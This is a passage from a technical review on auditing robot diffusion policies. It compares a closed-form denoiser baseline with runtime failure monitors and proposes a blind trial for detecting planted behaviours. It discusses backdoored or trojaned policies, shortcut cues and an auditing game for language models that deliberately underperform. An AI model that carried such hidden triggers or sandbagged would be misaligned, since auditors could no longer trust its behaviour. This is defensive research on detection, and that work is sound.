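Words can act as misleading cues too. According to *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), GR00T-N1.6 was 100% accurate on spatial instructions but only 5% accurate on semantic ones. The word "red" had accompanied a downward movement in training, and the policy still moved down when the red object was at the top. In *PerturBot*, Liu, Sima and colleagues (2026) describe a similar habit in movements, where a gripper may lift even after closing on nothing.

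Such a policy has nearly the same training loss as the intended one. *APT* (2026) shows that if the instruction adds at most $\varepsilon$ of information about the action once the image is known, then the best policy that ignores the instruction has a loss within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy overall. In the two original datasets of Xing and colleagues, the viewpoint determines the instruction, so $\varepsilon$ is zero. The exact denoiser is defined as the minimiser of this loss, which leaves open which rule it follows on a new combination of viewpoint and instruction, so the auditor's similarity measure determines the rule.

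Suppose there are two demonstrations, one with instruction A, viewpoint A and action $-1$, and one with instruction B, viewpoint B and action $+1$. The robot now receives instruction A from viewpoint B. Let $d_v$ be the distance between the viewpoints and $d_l$ the distance between the instructions, each divided by its bandwidth. At high noise the formula gives

$$D^* = \tanh\left(\frac{d_v^2 - d_l^2}{4}\right).$$

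With $d_l = 4$ and $d_v = 1$, this is almost exactly $-1$, so the formula matches the instruction. With the two values swapped, it is almost exactly $+1$, so the formula matches the viewpoint. A policy that has learned the shortcut returns $+1$ in both cases, so its residual is about 2 in the first and about 0 in the second.

An auditor who compares raw camera images will probably be in the second case, because moving the camera changes nearly every pixel. The network may have the same bias. Xing and colleagues found that the parts of a large robot dataset differed more in their images than in their instructions, and they suggest that networks learn the features with larger differences first.

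Networks trained on the same data can also learn different rules. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues, 2026) trained several vision-language-action models on two tasks that each had their own viewpoint, so a model could take the shortcut of following the viewpoint instead of the instruction. SmolVLA, a small model, did not use the shortcut. After its pretrained vision-language component was replaced with the one π0 uses, it used the shortcut more than any other SmolVLA variant tested. A reference computed from the demonstrations and a fixed similarity measure is the same for all these models, so it cannot match both those that follow the instruction and those that follow the viewpoint.

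Instead of choosing a similarity measure, Gerigk and colleagues used the network's own. They recorded its internal state just before it produces an action, averaged this over each of the two training combinations, and then gave the network a crossed combination. Their score is

$$m = \frac{\lVert h - c_{\text{task}}\rVert - \lVert h - c_{\text{cue}}\rVert}{\lVert c_{\text{task}} - c_{\text{cue}}\rVert},$$

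where $h$ is the internal state for the crossed input, $c_{\text{task}}$ the average for the combination with the same instruction, and $c_{\text{cue}}$ the average for the one with the same viewpoint. A positive score means that the network treats the input like the one with the same viewpoint. Across 21 combinations of model and viewpoint difference, the score had a rank correlation of 0.83 with how often the policy actually took the shortcut. It requires no robot runs, but the auditor must already suspect a particular cue in order to cross it with the tasks.

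### A marker in two demonstrations

The audit's result depends heavily on which features the similarity measure includes. Suppose the robot is in the same position in 100 demonstrations. The action is $+1$ in 98 of them and $-1$ in the other two, where a coloured marker is visible on the table. The trained policy returns $-1$ whenever the marker is present, whatever the noisy action is.

If the similarity measure ignores the marker, all 100 demonstrations count equally at high noise, so the formula returns $(98 - 2)/100 = 0.96$ and the residual is $-1.96$. If the measure separates observations with the marker from those without it, only the two marked demonstrations count, so the formula returns $-1$ and the residual is 0.

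An intermediate choice is to treat the marker as a feature with the value 0 or 1 and its own bandwidth. The formula then returns intermediate values, such as 0.74 at a bandwidth of 0.5 and $-0.68$ at 0.3, and changes sign near 0.36. A small marker changes few pixels in a camera image, so using a measure based on the whole image would be close to ignoring the marker.

The noise level also matters. As the policy denoises towards $-1$, the noisy action is centred on $-1$. The table shows what the formula returns for such an action if it omits the marker.

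| Noise level $\sigma$ | Formula's output at $a = -1$ | Residual |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.96 | −1.96 |
| 2 | 0.93 | −1.93 |
| 1 | 0.74 | −1.74 |
| 0.7 | −0.09 | −0.91 |
| 0.5 | −0.97 | −0.03 |

At low noise, a noisy action near $-1$ almost certainly came from one of the two marked demonstrations, so the formula returns about $-1$ even though it ignores the marker. The action's direction is already set by then, so an auditor who checked only the last denoising rounds would find no gap between the policy and the formula.

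An auditor learns more from using both similarity measures than from using either one. The residual is large when the measure omits the marker and vanishes when the measure includes it, which suggests that the policy responds to the marker, or to something that goes with it, and that the demonstrations account for the response. The auditor can also identify the two recordings from their weights, which are 0.5 each. To look for unknown cues, an auditor could add features to the measure one at a time and check which ones remove the residual. However, a feature that differs in every recording, such as the time of day, would also remove the residual of any policy that copies its demonstrations, because it singles out one recording each time.

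None of this shows whether $-1$ is a mistake. The marker might mean that the right-hand side is blocked, in which case the policy has learned what the demonstrators meant. Or it might be a sticker that happened to be on the table when someone demonstrated the task badly, and then $-1$ would be a mistake.

### Behaviour that entered after the demonstrations

Suppose the two marked demonstrations are removed from the example, but the policy still returns $-1$ when the marker is present because somebody fine-tuned it on other data or altered its weights directly. None of the 98 remaining demonstrations contains the marker, so the marker adds the same distance to all of them, and this common term cancels in the softmax. The formula therefore returns $+1$ for every choice of marker bandwidth, and the residual is $-2$.

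This is the most promising case for an exact baseline, because the result no longer depends on whether the auditor thought to include the marker. But the reference data must be complete. If the developers openly fine-tuned the policy, the reference must include their new demonstrations, so that the residual reflects only what the declared data do not explain. If a large model's pretraining data are unavailable, many legitimate skills would also produce residuals.

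The exact denoiser is most useful when the auditor has the demonstrations but no trusted earlier version of the policy. An auditor who has a trusted copy from before the change can compare the two networks directly, as with a clone and its reward-trained successor, without the formula.

A large residual does not prove that somebody tampered with the policy. An ordinary policy might also do something strange when it sees an unfamiliar marker, because the training loss does not constrain its response. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026) reports on a US government research programme that looked for deliberately planted behaviours in neural networks. The programme found that networks often develop similar weaknesses on their own by learning incorrect shortcuts from their training data.

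The larger difficulty is that the residual appears only on inputs that elicit the behaviour. When the marker is absent, the altered policy returns $+1$, as the formula does. Reese and colleagues describe planted behaviours as dormant during normal testing, so an auditor could compute the residual on thousands of ordinary observations and find no sign of them.

The closest existing work suggests that unintended behaviour leaves traces in the denoising process when an input elicits it. *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains a small model on ordinary prompts to predict how an image generator's internal quantities change from one denoising step to the next. A large difference between the predicted and actual change marks a prompt as suspicious. For five kinds of planted behaviour in Stable Diffusion 1.5, this method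 separated ordinary prompts from prompts that elicit the planted behaviour with 97% to 99% accuracy.

Their reference is learned from the suspect generator's normal operation, so it describes what is usual for that generator, whereas an exact denoiser would describe what the training data support. The researchers also supplied the eliciting prompts themselves, so the accuracy does not show how often an auditor would come across one.

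### What a usable test needs

An auditor first has to know how large the residual is in policies with nothing wrong. The auditor can measure this directly by training new policies on the same demonstrations with different random seeds and computing the residual for each. If the auditor trains 19 such policies, an audited policy with nothing wrong has a 1 in 20 chance of having a larger residual than all of them. The 192 networks that Zhao and colleagues trained on random halves of their data would allow a much stricter test. The new policies should train for as long as the audited policy did, because policies trained on separate halves of the data become less alike late in training.

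Retraining with new seeds alone would miss a problem that comes from the data. In the original marker example, every policy trained on all 100 demonstrations might learn to return $-1$ at the marker, so the suspect policy would look normal. Training on random halves of the data is more informative, because about 25% of the halves contain neither marked demonstration, and policies trained on those halves would have no basis for returning $-1$ there. If the actions at the marker varied widely, the auditor could infer that the behaviour depends on a few demonstrations.

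The alarm threshold should vary with the noise level. *Backdoor Sentinel* (2026) found that a single low threshold for an image generator accumulates false alarms in the later denoising steps, while a single high one misses anomalies in the early steps. Li and colleagues found the middle steps most informative for images. In the marker example the early steps are most informative, so an auditor cannot reuse thresholds from image models unchanged.

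The alarm threshold should also account for the number of checks. If each of the roughly 3,800 network calls in a full Push-T episode had an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, 98% of normal episodes would contain at least one. The auditor should therefore measure each residual relative to what is usual at its noise level, record the largest in each normal episode, and use those maxima to set the threshold.

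Reese and colleagues judge that searching for inputs that elicit the behaviour was arguably the most successful approach in their programme, although it needs a lot of computing. Statistics of the network's weights were quicker to compute but became much less effective on large networks.

For a robot policy, the search could look for observations where the residual is far outside its normal range. An unrestricted search would mostly find observations unlike any demonstration, where the formula is a poor guide to the right action. The auditor should therefore limit the search to changes the robot could encounter, such as new objects or different lighting. The auditor should also run the same search on the newly trained policies, to avoid comparing the largest residual from thousands of attempts with a threshold meant for a single attempt.

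The auditor also has to connect the residual to what the robot does. Sun and colleagues compared versions of a policy by the error in their generated actions, because the denoising loss is often a poor guide to closed-loop performance. An auditor could run the policy twice from the same state with the same random numbers, once unchanged and once with the exact denoiser replacing the network at the suspicious noise levels. If the robot does the same thing both times, the residual had no practical effect in that state. If the runs differ, someone still has to judge which is better, and the exact denoiser may be at fault, since it performed poorly on the Can task.

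### A blind trial

A blind trial could show whether this kind of audit works. One team would prepare a collection of policies, some with planted behaviours, and another team would audit them without knowing which ones had them.

The first team might train 120 policies on a task like Push-T. Sixty would have no planted behaviour, but some of these should be fine-tuned in harmless ways so that the auditors cannot succeed just by noticing that a policy has changed. Another 20 would learn an unwanted behaviour from demonstrations that the auditors also receive. Another 20 would be trained on data in which an irrelevant cue always accompanies one of the actions. The last 20 would acquire the unwanted behaviour through a later change that the first team keeps secret. Training all 120 would take about three weeks on a single consumer graphics card, based on the time that Mishra and Manchester report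 for one Push-T policy.

Before seeing any of these policies, the auditors would fix their similarity measure, their thresholds and how much they will search. For each policy, they would then give a verdict and an input that demonstrates the problem. Based on the mathematics, the residual should not reveal the behaviours in the shared demonstrations, results for the misleading cues should depend on the similarity measure, and the secret changes should be the easiest to detect if the search finds the right inputs.

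The size of the trial determines what the auditors can conclude. If they raise no false alarms on the 60 clean policies, they can be 95% confident that the true false-alarm rate is below 5%. If they detect all 20 secret changes, they can be equally confident that the true detection rate for changes of that kind is at least 86%.

Earlier trials with language models were too small for such estimates. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes a game in which one team of auditors had to identify which of ten models were deliberately underperforming, and states that the game cannot provide detection rates. Some techniques looked promising once the researchers knew the answers, but the researchers do not count this as evidence that the techniques would have worked blind. *AuditBench* (2026) has since provided a larger set of language models with implanted behaviours for comparing auditing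 tools.

For robot policies, *TMT* (2026) reports detection and false-alarm rates for a detector based on a network's internal activity. With thresholds set on normal runs, the detector flagged 100%, 83% and 74% of the runs that elicited three kinds of planted behaviour, and 0.6%, 9% and 0% of normal runs. The comparison with other detectors was post hoc.

The trial should also include auditors who do not use the exact denoiser. An auditor who can train new policies on the demonstrations could compare the suspect policy's actions with theirs, and this might reveal a secret change just as well. The exact denoiser would then be worth using only if it found more of the planted behaviours, needed fewer resources, or led the auditors to the responsible demonstrations more often.

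Even an audit that performs well would raise mostly false alarms if planted behaviours are rare. Suppose 1 in 100 policies has a planted behaviour, and an audit flags 90% of those policies and 5% of the rest. Only about 15% of the flagged policies would then have a planted behaviour.

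## Other detectors of unwanted behaviour in robot policies

Detection performance has been measured for several other detectors of misbehaving robot policies, but not for the exact denoiser. Most of these detectors check a policy while it runs and raise an alarm if a score passes a threshold.

An alarm can mean that the robot is receiving an unfamiliar observation, is about to fail at its task, or is competently doing something the designers did not want. Each of these can happen without the others. For example, a robot may succeed in an unfamiliar kitchen, drop a cup in a familiar one, or put every block neatly into the wrong bin. Almost all the published figures are for task failure, usually given as a detection rate (the share of failed runs that the detector flags) and a false-alarm rate (the share of successful runs that it flags).

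### Unfamiliar observations

The Action Lookup Table, which replays the recording most similar to the current camera images, also flags unfamiliar scenes. It computes the cosine similarity between the encoded observation and every stored frame. If the highest similarity is below a threshold $\gamma$, the robot switches to a safe fallback. He and colleagues tested this on one familiar scene and seven altered ones, always placing the cup at a training position.

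| Input to the flag | Threshold $\gamma$ | Altered scenes flagged | Familiar scene flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images only | 0.9 | 7 of 7 | No |
| Images and gripper pose | 0.9 | 5 of 7 | No |
| Images only | 0.75 | 2 of 7 | No |

One familiar scene is too few to estimate a false-alarm rate. Unfamiliarity was also a poor predictor of failure in these results. With the lower threshold, the program flagged two scenes in which the diffusion policy had chosen the right movement and missed both scenes in which it had chosen a wrong one. He and colleagues add that the threshold needed careful tuning and that the approach will probably not scale well to large datasets.

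Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024) found the same problem in a larger test, reported in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*. In their simulated Close Box task, two mobile robots close a box. When the researchers changed the box's dimensions, the diffusion policy still succeeded in 41% of runs. Three detectors that compared encoded observations with those from earlier successful runs flagged every one of these runs, including the successful ones. The same approach did well on Push-T, because the policy mostly failed where the observations were unfamiliar.

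FAIL-Detect (Chen Xu and colleagues, 2025) learns what is normal from successful runs alone. It trains a flow-matching model on encoded observations from those runs, then runs it backwards to turn each new observation into noise. A normal observation should produce what looks like ordinary Gaussian noise, so the score is the squared length of that noise. Römer, Kobras and colleagues tested this score on five tasks in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025). Its balanced accuracy, the average of the detection rate and the share of successes left unflagged, was 0.69, compared with 0.5 for guessing. It ranged from 0.55 on Push-T to 0.92 on pushing a chair.

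An exact denoiser adds nothing here. Its weights always sum to one, so if every recording is equally far from the current observation, the formula gives the same output whether that distance is small or enormous. An auditor could recover the lost information from the sum before normalization. But for a small bandwidth $h$,

$$-2h^2 \log \sum_i \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert o - o_i\rVert^2}{2h^2}\right) \approx \min_i \lVert o - o_i\rVert^2,$$

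which is just the squared distance to the nearest recorded observation.

### Plans that change from one chunk to the next

A policy that plans 16 steps and executes the first 8 before replanning predicts the last 8 twice, once in the old chunk and once in the new. If the two predictions keep disagreeing, the policy may be about to fail. Agia and colleagues built this idea into a monitor called Sentinel.

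Sentinel samples a batch of chunks at every decision and measures the statistical distance $\hat D$ between the old and new distributions for the overlapping steps. Comparing distributions matters when there are several good actions. If a policy goes left or right with equal probability, two single samples will disagree half the time even though nothing has changed, while the two distributions are identical. Sentinel adds up the distances over the run,

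$$\eta_t = \sum_{\text{decisions up to } t} \hat D(\text{old plan},\ \text{new plan}),$$

and raises an alarm when the total exceeds a threshold. The researchers set the threshold so that 95% of the successful calibration runs stayed below it.

On Close Box, where the policy's failures were mostly erratic, this consistency check flagged 99% of failures and 6% of successes. It caught only 44% of failures in a second set of tests, where the policy mostly failed in a consistent way, for example by stalling or drifting off. Sentinel therefore also uses a vision-language model to assess, from video of the run and a description of the task, whether the robot is making progress. With both parts, Sentinel caught 93% of failures in the second set of tests, and the false-alarm rate rose by 7 percentage points.

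Römer and colleagues point out a weakness in the running total. Failed runs often last until the time limit, so they accumulate a higher total simply because they are longer. A detector can therefore be accurate without giving much warning. In their comparison on Push-T, which used Sentinel's data but different settings, the consistency check had a balanced accuracy of 0.71, whereas Agia and colleagues had reported over 0.90.

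Later versions compare single chunks, which takes much less computation. *ActProbe* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures the squared difference between overlapping predictions and the overall size of the commands in the current chunk. A small network turns the history of these two numbers into a probability of failure. Unlike Sentinel, ActProbe needs failed runs as well as successful ones for training. Single samples may be good enough because, as Pan and colleagues found, trained policies rarely seem to produce widely separated actions for the same observation.

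Huang and colleagues tested ActProbe mainly on vision-language-action models. Using only the first quarter of each run, ActProbe gave a failed run a higher score than a successful one about 76% of the time, averaged over nine tests. A nearest-neighbour distance computed from the policies' internal features did so 61% of the time. On tasks absent from the detector's training data, that distance fell to 53%, which is close to guessing.

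ActProbe was right in only 11 of 24 real-robot runs, compared with 5 for a detector that reads internal features and 1 for a single-sample version of Sentinel's check. On each task, either always raising an alarm or never raising one would have been right at least half the time.

An exact denoiser could help explain a disagreement between chunks. The auditor would run the closed-form policy on the same sequence of observations. If its plans also keep changing, the nearby demonstrations probably conflict or are too sparse. If its plans are steady, the cause is more likely in the network.

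### Requiring two signs of trouble

FIPER (Römer et al., October 2025) raises an alarm only when the observations are unfamiliar and the policy's actions are uncertain at about the same time.

FIPER measures unfamiliarity with two networks. The first has fixed random weights, and the second is trained to imitate the first's outputs on observations from successful runs. Their outputs should match on familiar observations and differ on new ones. FIPER measures uncertainty by sampling a batch of action chunks, sorting the predicted positions at each future step into bins, and computing the entropy.

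Entropy is more suitable than variance for a policy with several good actions. If half the samples are at $-1$ and half at $+1$, the variance is 1 and the entropy is $\log 2 = 0.69$. If the policy has no clear plan and its samples are spread evenly over 20 bins between $-1$ and $+1$, the variance falls to about 0.33 but the entropy rises to $\log 20 = 3.0$.

FIPER adds up each score over a short recent window, so a brief anomaly does not trigger an alarm and long runs are not penalized for their length. The table compares FIPER's results with Sentinel's.

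| Detector | Test | Failed runs flagged | Successful runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of images (general-purpose encoder) | Close Box | 100% | 32% |
| Chunk consistency alone | Close Box | 99% | 6% |
| Sentinel | Close Box | 100% | 13% |
| Sentinel | Pushing a chair, real robot | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| FIPER | Five tasks, two of them on real robots | 91% | 35% |
| FIPER, with either sign sufficient | Same five tasks | 100% | 95% |

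The rows come from different tests, so they do not show that Sentinel is better than FIPER. When Römer and colleagues ran the detectors on the same five tasks, FIPER had a balanced accuracy of 0.78 and Sentinel's consistency check had 0.68. On average, FIPER raised its alarms 30% of the way through the maximum episode length.

A false-alarm rate of 35% is high for practical use. If one run in ten fails, only about 22% of the alarms would come from failed runs. The researchers had aimed for a rate between 1% and 10%, but the type of threshold that performed best does not guarantee a false-alarm rate. With a type that does, FIPER flagged 16% of successes and 72% of failures. The guarantee covers only new successful runs that resemble the calibration runs, and the tests included altered objects and positions. An auditor who calibrates a residual on ordinary runs should expect the same problem.

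### Measuring error with the policy's own denoiser

Some methods add noise to a finished action and have the policy remove it. Agia and colleagues did this with the policy's own output and used the denoising loss as a failure score. On Close Box, the score flagged every failure and 9% of successes, but it did less well on Push-T.

This score resembles an exact-denoiser audit, but it compares the network only with itself. Suppose a policy returns the same recorded action for every noisy input at some observation. When noise is added to that action, the policy returns it again, so the loss is zero even if the action is completely wrong for the situation. A perfect policy for the linear expert has a positive loss, because its actions vary. The score therefore measures how little the policy's actions vary at a given observation.

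*Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (Wang and Kantor, September 2026) uses recorded expert actions instead. The method adds a chosen amount of noise to the expert's action chunk and lets the policy denoise it from there, a procedure called partial denoising. As the amount of noise increases, the result shifts from close to the expert's chunk to nearly the policy's own choice.

The intermediate steps are there to handle alternative routes. If the expert went left and the policy would go right, the distance between them is large even though the policy may be perfectly good. Partial denoising usually keeps the policy near the expert's route, so the remaining difference says more about its precision. Wang and Kantor run the blended actions in a simulator at 13 noise settings and measure the distance $x$ at which the robot settles from the expert's path. They then fit the curve

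$$x = \frac{W v}{v + \rho(1-v)},$$

where $v$ is the noise's share of the variance at the starting level and $\rho$ is how strongly the expert pulls compared with the policy. At $v = 1$ the expert has no influence and $x = W$, so $W$ estimates the policy's own error.

Wang and Kantor use the estimate to decide how far to shift recorded states when generating extra training examples of recovery. The method does not flag anything, and they report no detection or false-alarm rates. In a simulated task with a three-jointed arm, the extra examples raised the success rate by an average of 2.8 percentage points over the same expert corrections alone. The method matched the best fixed amount of noise without having to search for that amount. The expert was a motion planner, so it is unclear how well the method would work with corrections from people.

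An exact denoiser would show how much error to expect from a good policy here. For the linear expert with mean action $-1$, $s = 0.1$ and recorded action $-0.85$, partial denoising can start at $\sigma = 0.3$ with no fresh noise. The population optimum then returns actions that average $-0.95$ and typically lie about 0.14 from the recording, while a policy that has memorized the recording returns exactly $-0.85$. The perfect policy therefore appears to have more error than the memorized copy. An auditor could run the same procedure with both exact denoisers and see which result the trained policy resembles.

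### Features inside the network

Other detectors use the network's internal state, which comparing inputs and outputs leaves out. SAFE (Gu et al., 2025) trains a small network on successful and failed runs to predict failure from a policy's internal features. In a comparison by Huang and colleagues, one version of SAFE gave a failed run a higher failure score than a successful one 76% of the time on tasks it had trained on, but 65% of the time on new tasks. They think it does worse on new tasks because the features mix the scene's appearance with the policy's behaviour.

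Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-FAIL*, avoid the need for failed runs. They record the features just before the network's last layer for all the fine-tuning data and compute their mean $\mu_j$ and covariance $\Sigma_j$ for each step $j$ of the action chunk. At run time, the score is the largest squared Mahalanobis distance over the steps:

$$\max_j\ (f_j - \mu_j)^\top \Sigma_j^{-1}(f_j - \mu_j).$$

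The features $f_j$ also depend on the noisy action, so Seligmann and colleagues always compute them from the same sample of pure noise. Any change in the score then comes from the observation. An auditor could also fix the noise sample when comparing residuals across observations at the highest noise level.

VLA-FAIL raises an alarm if either this distance or the score from a single-sample consistency check is too high. The consistency check worked well when the robot made jerky movements, while the feature distance tended to catch more failures when the robot kept retrying an action or fell back on a default movement that did not suit the scene. In tests on six real tasks with two models, average precision ranged from 0.63 to 1.00. Average precision is roughly the share of alarms that are correct, averaged over possible thresholds, so it does not give a false-alarm rate for any particular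 threshold. The monitor added only 1 to 3 milliseconds per decision.

A detector can use internal features without explaining what they do. To find out what they do, researchers intervene on them. *Mechanistic interpretability for steering vision-language-action models* (2025) is an early example of work on steering, or changing a policy's behaviour by altering its internal state. According to *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), researchers have extracted directions from the network's layers that change how fast or how high a robot moves. Others have used linear probes, simple classifiers trained on internal features, to read out spatial relations between objects and the target of a movement.

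These methods start from a concept the researcher has chosen. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) explains that sparse autoencoders instead break the internal state down into many features, which people can often interpret and only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers have trained sparse autoencoders on π0.5 and checked the resulting features by strengthening or removing them.

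Such interventions can show why a policy acts as it does. In the driving example, a policy that brakes for the dashboard light can have the same residual on every recorded observation as one that brakes for hazards. A researcher who finds the internal feature for the light can remove it and see whether the policy still brakes. A researcher with access only to inputs and outputs would need an image with a hazard but no light to run the same test.

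A probe alone is weaker evidence, because a network may contain information that it does not use. Strengthening a feature shows that it can affect the action, while removing it tests whether the policy was relying on it. The steering experiments cover properties such as speed and height, and do not provide detection rates for unwanted behaviour. *TMT*, whose detector reads internal activity, reports such rates, but for planted behaviours.

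### Competent behaviour that nobody wanted

Failure monitors get little signal from a policy that competently does the wrong thing. A policy that learned to put blocks in the wrong bins receives familiar observations, makes steady plans and has low uncertainty about its actions. Seligmann and colleagues acknowledge that VLA-FAIL can miss a policy that confidently stops or ignores its instruction.

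Sentinel's vision-language model has a better chance of recognizing a policy with a different goal, because it receives a description of the task and can compare the robot's progress with it. But Agia and colleagues produced their failures by changing the sizes and positions of objects, so the 93% detection rate does not show how well Sentinel would recognize such a policy. A policy might also complete its task but do something unwanted on the way, such as pushing a cup off the table. If people label those runs as successes and use them for calibration, the monitor treats the behaviour as normal.

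An exact denoiser can help if the behaviour came from a later change to the policy, as in the example of the altered policy that returns $-1$ at a marker absent from all the demonstrations. The residual separates this policy from an unaltered one that still returns $+1$ there. A detector of unfamiliar observations that uses only the camera image gives both policies the same score, and checks on their actions find nothing because both policies are consistent and certain.

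A plain lookup would also separate them, because the nearest recording has the action $+1$. The exact formula improves on the lookup when nearby demonstrations contain different actions. In the example with two demonstrations, the robot is at $o = 0.4$, slightly closer to the recording that goes left. Suppose the policy goes right and its noisy action has reached $+1$ at $\sigma = 0.5$. The nearest recording has the action $-1$, so a lookup gives a difference of 2. With a bandwidth of 0.3, the exact denoiser returns 0.998, because the data also support going right, and the residual is almost zero. With a bandwidth of 0.1, it returns $-0.76$, so the result is close to the lookup's. A blind trial should therefore include a plain nearest-neighbour comparison, which takes less compute and may find most of the same problems.
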